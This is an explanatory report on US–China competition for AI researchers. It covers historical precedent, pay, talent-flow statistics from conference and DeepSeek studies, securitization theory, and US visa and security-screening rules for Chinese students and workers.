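# Competition for AI Researchers: Immigration, Security Screening and Espionage Cases

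## Why do governments treat AI researchers as a security matter?

AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test artificial intelligence systems. There are few leading researchers, and many of them work outside the country where they were born. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, compete for these researchers and monitor them, using work visas, recruitment money, travel restrictions, background screening and criminal prosecutions.

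Governments treated rocket scientists in much the same way in the 1950s, and the best-known case is Qian Xuesen. Qian left China in 1935 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He belonged to the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to GALCIT's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a biographical page from Caltech's aerospace laboratories. In 1950 the US Army withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. The immigration service ordered his deportation, but the government then held him in Los Angeles County for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the government let him leave in exchange for captured American pilots, and he went on to lead the program that built China's Dongfeng missiles. Dan Kimball, a Navy under-secretary who had tried to keep him,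 called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did". *The China Cloud*, a 1960s American book quoted by UnHerd (2024), estimated that without him China would have had nuclear weapons and rockets to carry them only in the late 1970s. That estimate is speculative, and China also had Soviet missiles and advisers to learn from.

### Know-how that moves with people

A few people can matter this much because of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and spreads mainly when people change jobs. In AI, much of it concerns pretraining, the long and costly first stage in which a large model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report by 智能涌现 on the Chinese hiring market, explains that Chinese researchers speak of a model's "recipe", which includes its size, the proportions of different data, the order of the training steps and many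 small tricks. Researchers learn the recipe from failed runs. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over a hundred million (about $14 million), so someone who already knows which approaches fail can save an employer far more than their salary. The report compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where patents never fully captured the process settings and manufacturing know-how.

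Few people get the practice because few organizations can pay for it. One headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in all of China could lead a large pretraining project. Another recruiter, cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. Headhunters profit from scarcity, so their counts should be treated with some caution. Still, a human-resources employee at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, remembered a 2024 target list with only a few hundred names, the same order of magnitude as the first headhunter's estimate.

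*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles (2026)* reviews earlier research on "learning by hiring", which found that firms acquire technical know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers. It also notes that restrictions on mobility materially affect how much outside knowledge a firm can absorb. In a recent Chinese example, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had worked on pretraining for images and video at Alibaba, in 2024. 智能涌现 credits him with the rapid progress that led to ByteDance's video generator, Seedance. Such examples are a biased sample, because reporters write about the hires that worked.

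ByteDance also keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research fields, according to an employee, so that if a competitor hires away one entire team, the other can fill the gap. This suggests that a group usually knows a recipe, and that a departing researcher more often copies it than deprives the employer of it. The employer may therefore lose little in absolute terms even when a competitor gains a lot.

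### What companies pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta made offers with few precedents for salaried staff to assemble a team to build "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of a university program, got a deal of $250 million over four years, according to New York Times figures in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Fortune (2025) put the package for Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple, at $200 million over several years. Meta's research scientists ordinarily earned between $305,000 and $581,000 a year at the time.

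Such figures can mislead because reporters mix offers with pay. The largest, an offer to Andrew Tulloch of up to $1.5 billion, depended on top bonuses and a strong share price, and he turned it down. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Tulloch joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms. He was leaving again by September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

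Company accounts are firmer evidence of pay. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. That figure covers all staff, not only researchers. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each. The average was £1.1 million the year before, and the biggest packages go to researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

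Chinese pay is lower but has risen fast. *毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战* (杨, 2026) cites figures from the outlet LatePost, according to which ByteDance's offers to the graduates it most wanted rose from about 1.5 million yuan a year in 2024 to over 6 million (more than $800,000) for some core posts in 2026. Accounts of the highest pay differ. ChinaTechNews reports that elite specialists now reach 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, while 智能涌现 reports packages above 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company.

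The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that employers base these sums on what they would lose if a competitor got the researcher, not on the value of what the researcher produces. On this account, the premium goes to whichever task is the current bottleneck and moves when the bottleneck does. Governments that worry about researchers reason in a similar way about what they would lose if another state got them.

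High pay has not kept researchers from leaving. According to a count cited by 宁, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The United States loses little when a researcher leaves Meta for Google, but governments start to take an interest when the new employer is foreign, as when Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google DeepMind, took charge of ByteDance's model team.

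### If AI systems do the research

These reasons depend on people doing the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it, which could make human researchers less valuable. A company has less need of a veteran who can diagnose a failing training run if software can do it. Automation may also put into writing what researchers now know only from experience. An engineer who drops a bad setting may never note down why, but an AI agent works through code, logs and instructions that a company can store and search.

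Something similar may happen to the know-how that people already have. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves (2026)* presents evidence that language models can infer the unstated knowledge behind experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices. Its examples of fields rich in such knowledge include manufacturing and drug discovery. The knowledge behind a very large training run would probably be harder to infer, because each run costs so much that there are few decisions to learn from.

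On the other hand, if thousands of AI agents carry out whatever experiments a research director picks, the director's judgment could affect far more work than before. The few people with good judgment would then become more valuable, and everyone below them less so. Pay doesn't show which of the two possibilities is right, because salaries were still rising in 2026 but so was the money behind them. 宁 puts the planned capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at more than $700 billion for the year, and expects salaries to adjust if that spending falls.

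If more know-how ends up in files, a foreign state could steal more of it without recruiting anyone, and a government would protect less of it by restricting where researchers may travel or work.

### Three fears, three kinds of measure

When a researcher moves, a government may fear losing the person's skill, losing written secrets, or seeing a rival gain either. Public debate tends to treat these fears as one. A hypothetical engineer who leads pretraining at a company in California can illustrate the differences.

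Suppose a researcher in the United States leaves for a laboratory in London and takes no files. The United States loses her skill and whatever she would have taught her younger colleagues, but no document has leaked and no rival has gained. The appropriate way to prevent this kind of loss is to make staying possible and attractive, through a secure visa, good pay and access to computing power. A state can also use an exit restriction, which stops or discourages a person from leaving the country, but this cannot make her work well, and it gives foreigners a reason not to come.

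Suppose instead that she stays in California and copies source code and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to a private account. The country still has her skill, but her employer has lost control of a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The useful measures are limiting who can open the files, recording who copies them, and prosecuting theft. A visa rule would not have stopped her, and her nationality matters little because an American-born colleague could copy the same files.

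If she takes a job in Beijing, again without taking files, she may have done nothing unlawful, because American trade secret law generally leaves employees free to use their general skill and experience in a new job. The US government worries about who benefits. The measures that address this are export controls, limits on work for particular foreign employers, and screening before a person gets access to sensitive work, all of which depend on the destination. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, is a "deemed export" to that person's country. These measures also affect many people who would never have gone to Beijing, and some of them may choose to work elsewhere. The same rule can therefore reduce a rival's gains and increase a government's own loss of skill.

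In Qian's case, American officials acted on all three fears and addressed none of them well. They searched his papers for secrets and found nothing classified. They confined him so that his knowledge would be out of date when he reached China, then let him leave and lost his skill for good. In 1998, the Defense Intelligence Agency was still confusing the loss of an expert with the loss of a missile design. It said in a briefing, since declassified, that Qian had worked on the Titan missile and that his move to China had transferred its technology. Aftergood (2008) showed that this cannot be true, because the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left the country.

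### Securitization and the security dilemma

The way people talk about a researcher's move partly determines whether it counts as a career decision or a danger to the nation. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it.

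The process begins when someone with standing, usually an official or a political leader, claims that something people value, such as the survival of the state, is under threat. An audience, which may be a legislature, the public, or the university administrators who would have to carry out a new rule, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed, such as confining a scientist for years without a criminal conviction. If the audience rejects it, the three scholars call the attempt only a "securitizing move".

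By this standard, much of the competition for AI researchers is not securitization. Meta's offers were unusually large but otherwise ordinary commerce, and prosecutors can try an engineer who steals files entirely under normal criminal law. The summary of CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes a "battle between Beijing and Washington" over researchers and engineers, which is the language of threat but involves no exceptional measure. A rule that barred one nationality from a field of study on national security grounds would come much closer to securitization.

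A securitized threat can still be real, since spies exist and some engineers do steal. Scholars use the concept to examine who made the claim, who accepted it and which normal rules gave way. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to see issues return to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over trade-offs. Didier Bigo, a political scientist who studies border control, has objected that security policy often grows through the daily routines of police and visa officers, without a dramatic announcement for any audience to accept. His objection has force for researchers, who are more likely to encounter security policy when they apply for a visa than in a leader's speech.

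A security dilemma arises between two states, rather than inside one as securitization does. When one state takes steps to protect itself, such as forbidding its AI researchers to travel, the other feels less safe and responds in kind. Both can end up less secure even if neither meant the other any harm.

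## Where do leading AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

How much the United States or China can gain or lose by restricting AI researchers depends on where those researchers train and whether they stay. There is no census of them, so most counts start from a conference, usually the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. Analysts treat researchers whose papers are accepted as the top tier of the field. They use the country of a researcher's first university degree as a stand-in for origin, and the country of the current employer or university as the place of work.

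### What a conference count misses

These proxies are crude. An engineer who grew up in Shanghai and earned a bachelor's degree at Berkeley counts as American, and a doctoral student listed as a paper's ninth author counts as much as the head of a laboratory. "Top tier" also covers many more researchers as the field has grown. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025.

The most serious gap is work that companies never publish. The few hundred people who can lead a large pretraining project work for employers with good reason to keep the results private, and they may not appear at conferences. News reports offer some information about them. When Meta presented its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers. All were immigrants and seven came from China, as Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

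Conference counts probably tilt the comparison in China's favor, because leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models while several Chinese competitors publish theirs. For example, a researcher from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The counts may understate the number of strong researchers at American companies, though it is hard to tell by how much.

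### Three counts, from 2019 to 2025

The longest series of counts began in June 2020, when MacroPolo (2020), the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, released its Global AI Talent Tracker. The tracker used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 29% had a first degree from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). However, 59% worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% at European ones. The United States thus had about three times as many top researchers as its own colleges had produced, and China was the largest foreign source.

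MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis with authors from NeurIPS 2022. The share of researchers with first degrees from China had risen to 47%. The share working outside their country of origin had fallen by 13 percentage points since 2019, to 42%. The United States still led by a wide margin among a much smaller group that MacroPolo called the top 2%.

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026, is the first report in MacroPolo's series to show more top researchers working in China than in the United States. It covers more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of everyone with a paper at NeurIPS 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at Carnegie China, a research center, after MacroPolo closed in 2025.

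| NeurIPS year | Authors with a Chinese first degree | Authors in the United States | Authors in China | Of those with a Chinese first degree, share in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% | 37% |
| 2022 | 47% | 42% | 28% | 57% |
| 2025 | 57% | 34% | 41% | 69% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. MacroPolo used small samples, while the 2025 count relies on career histories that authors enter themselves on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. AI tools helped process the data and people checked the results, as Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The new count also gives slightly different workplace figures for 2022 (46% for the United States and 27% for China), so a change of three or four points is weak evidence of a real shift. China's rise from 11% to 41% in six years is far too large to be explained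 by such differences.

Shares also don't show how much the field has grown. If the number of authors per paper had stayed constant, the conference would have had over twice as many US-based authors in 2025 as in 2019, and about 15 times as many based in China.

Nearly all of that growth came from people who studied in China. If 57% of authors have a Chinese first degree and 69% of those work in China, they make up about 39% of all authors. Everyone working in China makes up 41%. China has attracted few top researchers who began their studies elsewhere. For every author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

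The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is roughly the number of researchers who now work in the country minus the number who took a first degree there, so the figures appear to cover whole careers, not just moves during 2025. A country could have a large net gain for years after new arrivals had stopped.

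Far fewer AI researchers now seem to be moving to the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. This implies that about half of the decline happened in that year. Career databases often record moves late, which may exaggerate the most recent drop. Fortune (2026) reported that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

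The AI Index also ranks the United States first in the total number of AI researchers and developers. This seems to contradict the Carnegie count because the AI Index covers a different group, which includes many developers who would never submit a paper to NeurIPS. But mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for over half of the papers at another leading AI conference in 2026, according to SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper. Which country is "ahead" therefore depends on whether one counts elite authors, the whole workforce or published output, and none of these counts covers the people who train the best unpublished models.

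### The 87 who stayed

The counts cover a new group of authors each time, so they can't be used to tell whether any particular person moved. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore went back to the original sample of 675 researchers. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from a Chinese university and were at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

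This retention rate was higher than many people expected, given the pandemic, visa delays and criminal cases of the intervening years. It is close to the historical rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate and stayed long term. The figure is based on only 100 people. If they were a random sample of similar researchers, the true rate would probably lie between 79% and 92%.

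By 2025, 41 of those who stayed worked for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms, and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or working as postdoctoral researchers. All of them had published at a top conference by 2019, when China had far fewer places to do such work. Many have since had time to obtain permanent residence, buy houses and raise children in the United States.

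Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2026 has fewer ties to break than an established researcher, and Chinese companies now train models near the frontier and pay well. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that the United States is still keeping the researchers it has but losing its ability to attract new ones. The 2025 Carnegie count is consistent with this, as more researchers with Chinese first degrees now stay in China. Ma and Yang attribute this to better jobs at home and tighter American visa rules, but their data do not separate the two causes.

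The figure of 87 may also fall over time. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a website that maps China's AI industry, suggests that researchers who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. If so, some of the younger people in the 2019 sample have not yet reached the stage when they would decide. The Atlas includes only researchers who have had a Chinese affiliation, so it can show when researchers return but not what share return.

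The ten who left are important despite their small number. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American startups now build on them and on other Chinese models. A retention rate counts Yang's departure as one percent of the sample, which is a poor measure of what either country gained or lost.

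### Stay rates of doctoral graduates

Official statistics cover many more people but leave out the most recent graduates. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) uses a federal survey of where people with American doctorates in science and engineering were living on February 1, 2023. Among graduates on temporary visas who finished between 2017 and 2019, the stay rate, or share still in the United States, was about 73% (32,650 of 44,450), according to Jauregui-Volpe in an article for the Association of American Universities.

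The stay rate for Chinese citizens was 83%, and 85% for those who had graduated about five years earlier. In the more recent group, 86% of Indians, 97% of Iranians and only half of South Koreans stayed. About three quarters of all foreign graduates in computer and mathematical sciences stayed. The published rates are broken down by nationality and by field, but not by both together, so the rate for Chinese computer scientists could be higher or lower than either the Chinese rate or the rate for their field.

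In an older estimate for AI alone, CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, found in 2019 that around 90% of international AI doctoral students took a job in the United States after graduating and over 80% stayed for at least five years. In all these sources, most foreign graduates stayed, but everyone measured had graduated before the pandemic or, at the latest, before the policy changes of 2025.

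The newest evidence on actual departures comes from physics. Zhang (2026) reports in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* that 29% of non-citizens who received American physics doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year had left the country by the following winter, nearly double the previous year's rate. The rate among American citizens also rose over three years, from 5% to 9% to about 12%. Citizens need no visa to stay, so cuts to research funding probably explain part of the increase in both groups. Dan Gross, an economist at Duke University, noted that departures had been nearly as high before and wanted another year or two of data.

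AI graduates may well behave differently from physicists, because American companies compete to hire them and few depend on federal grants. Evidence from biomedicine is similar, though it concerns intentions. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) cites a survey of young biomedical researchers conducted before and after the government changed research funding. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 30.8% among foreign scientists and 15.8% among citizens.

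The next group of graduates may also be smaller. For fall 2026, fewer foreign students applied to American master's and doctoral programs than a year earlier, and universities made them fewer offers, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026). A high stay rate would not make up for this, since it applies only to students who came to the United States.

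### Who works at DeepSeek

A second line of research traces the backgrounds of researchers at one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Founded in 2023, it unsettled stock markets in January 2025 with a model that reasoned far better than most investors had expected from China. Its technical papers name hundreds of contributors, so outsiders can see who has worked on its models, which is unusual for a leading laboratory.

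Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Hoover Institution, Stanford, April 2025) traces the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalog of research that records the institutions authors list on their publications. More than half of the researchers had never left China to study or work, according to *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the study. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

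A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two newer papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with available affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share was 55.2% a year earlier, so it barely changed while the group grew by more than half.

"Over half" describes only the people with records. If all 85 of the others had worked abroad, the share of home-trained authors would fall to 41%, and if none had, it would rise to 65%. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure, since people without a publication history are often young engineers hired straight from university. OpenAlex would also miss a master's degree abroad that led to no publication, and such catalogs sometimes confuse people who share a name, a common problem when Chinese names are written in Roman letters.

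The company's core researchers are more international than the rest. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for the whole pool is 681, but a few highly cited authors can raise an average far above the median, so the gap between the two groups is probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

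Most of these 80 people now work in China. Among all authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up there. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them also went back. Johnston and Zegart found that how long people stayed in the United States did not predict whether they returned, and conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow. Everyone in the study contributed to a DeepSeek paper, so the sample consists mainly of people who had already chosen a Chinese employer and excludes those who, for example, studied in California and stayed at Google. Thirteen people are also too few to establish that length of stay makes no difference.

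The finding about researchers who never left China is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on knowing who stayed in America. It shows that a company can reach the frontier of AI with a staff trained mostly at home. DeepSeek is only one company, but China trains many scientists and engineers. Its universities awarded 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, according to the National Science Board, compared with 45,000 in the United States, where many of the graduates are foreign.

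### Why both findings can be true

Sheehan and Zhuang ask what became of Chinese researchers who were in the United States, while Johnston and Zegart ask where DeepSeek's researchers came from. The United States can retain most of the first group even if most of the second trained in China. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, and 870 stay while 100 return to a Chinese industry that employs 2,000 people. The United States has kept 87% of its Chinese researchers, but returnees make up only 5% of the Chinese workforce, and nearly everyone else there may never have left China.

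The Chinese industry can then double in size by hiring local graduates, even if no more researchers leave California. The conference counts show roughly this pattern between 2019 and 2025. "Brain drain" is a poor description of it, because the United States lost few of the researchers it had. The US share fell mainly because China produced more researchers and more of them never moved to the United States.

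### Visa limits as leverage

An American government could refuse visas to Chinese students and researchers to try to slow Chinese AI, or threaten to do so to win concessions. But if 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States, turning away 100 students would deprive the country of about 83 future researchers and deny American training to about 17 people who would have taken it back to China. To justify this, the government would have to believe that keeping one returnee from training in America is worth losing about five people who would have stayed.

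That ratio depends heavily on the stay rate. It is three to one at the 75% rate found among computer scientists and mathematicians of all nationalities, and would be one to one if only half of new graduates stayed. The calculation also assumes that the people turned away would learn nothing comparable elsewhere, but many would study in China, Singapore or Europe, and some would end up working for Chinese companies. On the other hand, returnees like Yang Zhilin can be worth far more to China than an average graduate is to the United States. A policy that could identify such people in advance would look much better than a general limit, but few admissions officers in 2015 could have predicted that Yang would found Moonshot.

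Limits that unsettle researchers already in the country could also drive them out. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers are wary of traveling abroad in case officials refuse to let them back in. If enough of them left, the United States would lose experienced people and their tacit knowledge, which is worth more to a competitor than a first-year student's potential.

The DeepSeek findings raise doubts about whether the threat would work. Visa rules don't affect the 145 authors who built their careers entirely in China, and a government that wants its graduates to stay home might not mind if fewer of them could leave. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reads the Hoover study as showing that visa curbs and export controls cannot close the gap by themselves. Access to American universities still gives the United States some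 leverage, since about three in ten of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had an American affiliation, and they were the most cited. But that leverage has weakened as Chinese universities and companies have improved, and it will probably keep weakening whether or not the United States uses it.

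## How do visa rules decide which countries get AI researchers?

No single American official decides whether a foreign AI researcher can build a career in the United States. A Chinese student needs a series of approvals over ten years or more, and the officials who grant them work under different laws and rarely see her whole case. Suppose that she has a computer science degree from a university in Shanghai and a place in a machine-learning doctoral program in California. She would normally pass through most of these stages:

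| Stage | Who decides | Usual time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student visa (F-1) | An officer at a US consulate | Days or weeks after the interview | The officer doubts that she will go home, or a China-specific bar applies |
| Security review | The State Department, with other agencies | Weeks to months | A refusal, or no answer before term begins |
| OPT, the work permission for graduates | US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) | Up to several months | A missed deadline, or too long without a job |
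| H-1B work visa | USCIS, at an employer's request | Registration in March, work from October | USCIS does not select her registration |
| O-1 visa, the main alternative | USCIS, at an employer's or agent's request | About three weeks for an extra fee | The officer finds her record good but not exceptional |
| Green card (permanent residence) | USCIS, within annual limits | Several years for people born in China | A rejected petition, or a lost job during the wait |

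### Entering as a student

When an American university admits a foreign student, it issues a form confirming her place and funding, which she takes to a visa interview at a consulate. Under American law, the consular officer must presume that she wants to immigrate unless she shows otherwise. This is an odd test for Chinese doctoral students, because most stay in the United States after graduating. If the officer refuses her a visa, she can apply again, but courts very rarely review such decisions.

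The officer can also put the case on hold and ask Washington for a security opinion, which is common for research with possible military uses. The FBI and other agencies may then check her background. No law sets a deadline, so a review that finds nothing can still delay her by a year if it runs past the start of term.

Since 2018, consulates have given some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics visas valid for one year instead of the usual five. A visa only controls entry, so a student can stay and finish her degree after it expires. But if she then goes home for a funeral or a conference, she needs a new visa to return and might face another review. This is one reason Chinese researchers in the United States are wary of traveling.

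One published comparison shows visas for Chinese students falling 34%, from 61,075 in 2024 to 40,034, but it probably covers only one summer season. The 2024 figure can't cover the whole year, because the State Department's monthly tables show about 73,800 F-1 visas for Chinese students from January to September alone. It is about the right size for May to August, when most students apply. Some students whose cases were delayed may have received visas later.

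The number of F-1 visas issued to mainland Chinese students has also fallen over the longer term, from about 106,000 in the 2019 fiscal year. These figures cover everyone from language students to doctoral candidates, and they fall when fewer people apply as well as when officers refuse more applicants, so they can't show how many machine-learning researchers the United States has turned away.

### Rules aimed at China

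Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, is the main visa rule explicitly based on security concerns. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The proclamation uses that term for China's efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of Americans and people in fields that the government considers irrelevant to the strategy. President Biden kept the rule in force.

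The government has not published a list of the institutions, so universities and lawyers have had to infer it from refusals. Many of these involved seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defense industry, including Beihang University in Beijing. The student from Shanghai would probably pass, while a classmate with a first degree from Beihang probably would not, even if both planned to work on the same problem with the same professor.

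CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. The State Department refused 1,964 applications under it in the 2021 fiscal year. The estimate may have been too high, or many graduates of the affected universities may not have bothered to apply. The pandemic also reduced applications that year.

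A rule of this kind is more selective than a general limit on Chinese students, so the United States might lose fewer people who would have stayed. That depends on whether graduates of the listed universities are more likely to return to China or work for its military, and where someone earned a first degree is weak evidence of either. The rule also leaves a large gap because it covers student and exchange visas but not work visas. A Beihang graduate who earned a doctorate in Toronto could still take a job at a California company and have access to more valuable secrets than most university laboratories hold.

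On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader measure, under which the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", and would examine future applicants more closely. The party has about 100 million members, and Rubio did not define the fields, so nearly any Chinese student of AI could have felt at risk.

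The US government soon backed down. During trade talks in June, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled. Beijing had protested against the announcement, and the two governments seem to have been bargaining over the students. Even so, a student choosing between California and Toronto in 2025 had to consider that US policy might change again during a five- or six-year degree.

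### Fixed terms for students

Until 2026, border officers admitted students for "duration of status", which let students stay as long as they remained enrolled and followed the rules. If a doctorate took longer than planned, a university official extended the student's record. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule that replaces these open-ended stays with fixed terms.

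In the version DHS proposed in August 2025, a term would last as long as the student's program, up to four years. Anyone who needed longer would have to apply to USCIS. The proposal would also cut the period for leaving the country after graduation from 60 days to 30 and restrict graduate students' freedom to change programs.

A four-year limit suits a bachelor's degree, but American doctorates in computer science usually take five or six years. Nearly every doctoral student would therefore need at least one extension, often while finishing a thesis or applying for jobs. A federal officer, rather than the university, would decide whether the extra time was justified. If USCIS approved these requests quickly, students would mainly face extra paperwork, but a backlog could leave them uncertain of their status while companies in other countries were making them offers.

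DHS justified the fixed terms partly on security grounds, arguing that regular checks would help it catch fraud, espionage and overstays. The terms apply to every nationality, but Chinese doctoral students could be affected more than others because each new application can lead to another security review.

### From graduation to a work visa

After her doctorate, the student can work for 12 months on OPT, and for another 24 because her degree is in a scientific field. Her university recommends her and USCIS issues the permit. For the additional 24 months, her employer must have a formal training plan and use the government's system for checking that workers are eligible for employment. OPT was created by regulation, so an administration could narrow it without an act of Congress.

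Those three years matter mainly because they give her several attempts at an H-1B. Congress limits new H-1Bs for most private employers to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. A company must register her in March, and USCIS may not select her. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap, so she could become a professor without entering the selection.

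USCIS used to select H-1B registrations at random. A new system that took effect in February 2026 gives better odds to registrations with higher wage levels, according to *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, a guide from the immigration services company Envoy Global. The law firm Fragomen says the wage level depends on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. A salary of $150,000 might therefore rank high for a programmer in Ohio and low for a research scientist in San Francisco.

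When DHS proposed the system, it estimated that a registration at the highest of four wage levels would have a 61% chance of selection, compared with 15% at the lowest. If those odds held for three years, the chance of being selected at least once would be 94% at the highest level and 39% at the lowest. The change helps companies that pay AI researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year and hurts young start-ups that offer shares in place of salary, where some future leaders of the field begin.

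The odds in 2026 may have been better than DHS expected. Large outsourcing companies submitted 92% fewer registrations, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). The new selection system and the fee introduced in September 2025 could both have contributed.

An AI researcher who isn't selected may still qualify for an O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no annual cap. An applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, including published articles, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance and high pay. A recent machine learning PhD graduate who has published at NeurIPS, reviewed papers for it and accepted an offer from a leading laboratory could plausibly meet three of them.

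Even after an applicant meets three criteria, the officer still judges whether the whole record places them among the small group at the top of the field. Published research makes this easier to prove. An engineer whose best work is a confidential training recipe may be more valuable to a company than the average NeurIPS author, yet have much less to show an immigration officer.

### The $100,000 fee

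The best-known recent restriction on skilled workers was mainly a labor policy measure. On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000. In it, he claimed that companies used the program to hire foreigners instead of Americans and hold down salaries, according to AIP. He also alleged that some abuses threatened national security. The fee applied to all nationalities, but Indians had the most to lose because they received 71% of approved petitions in fiscal year 2024, against about 12% for people born in China, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026).

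The fee would not have applied to the student in California, because it did not cover people who changed from student status to an H-1B inside the United States. But if she had flown home while USCIS was still considering the petition, her employer would have had to pay, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2026). An employer that recruited her directly from Beijing or London would also have had to pay. The government could make exceptions in the national interest, but Envoy Global quotes USCIS as calling these "extraordinarily rare".

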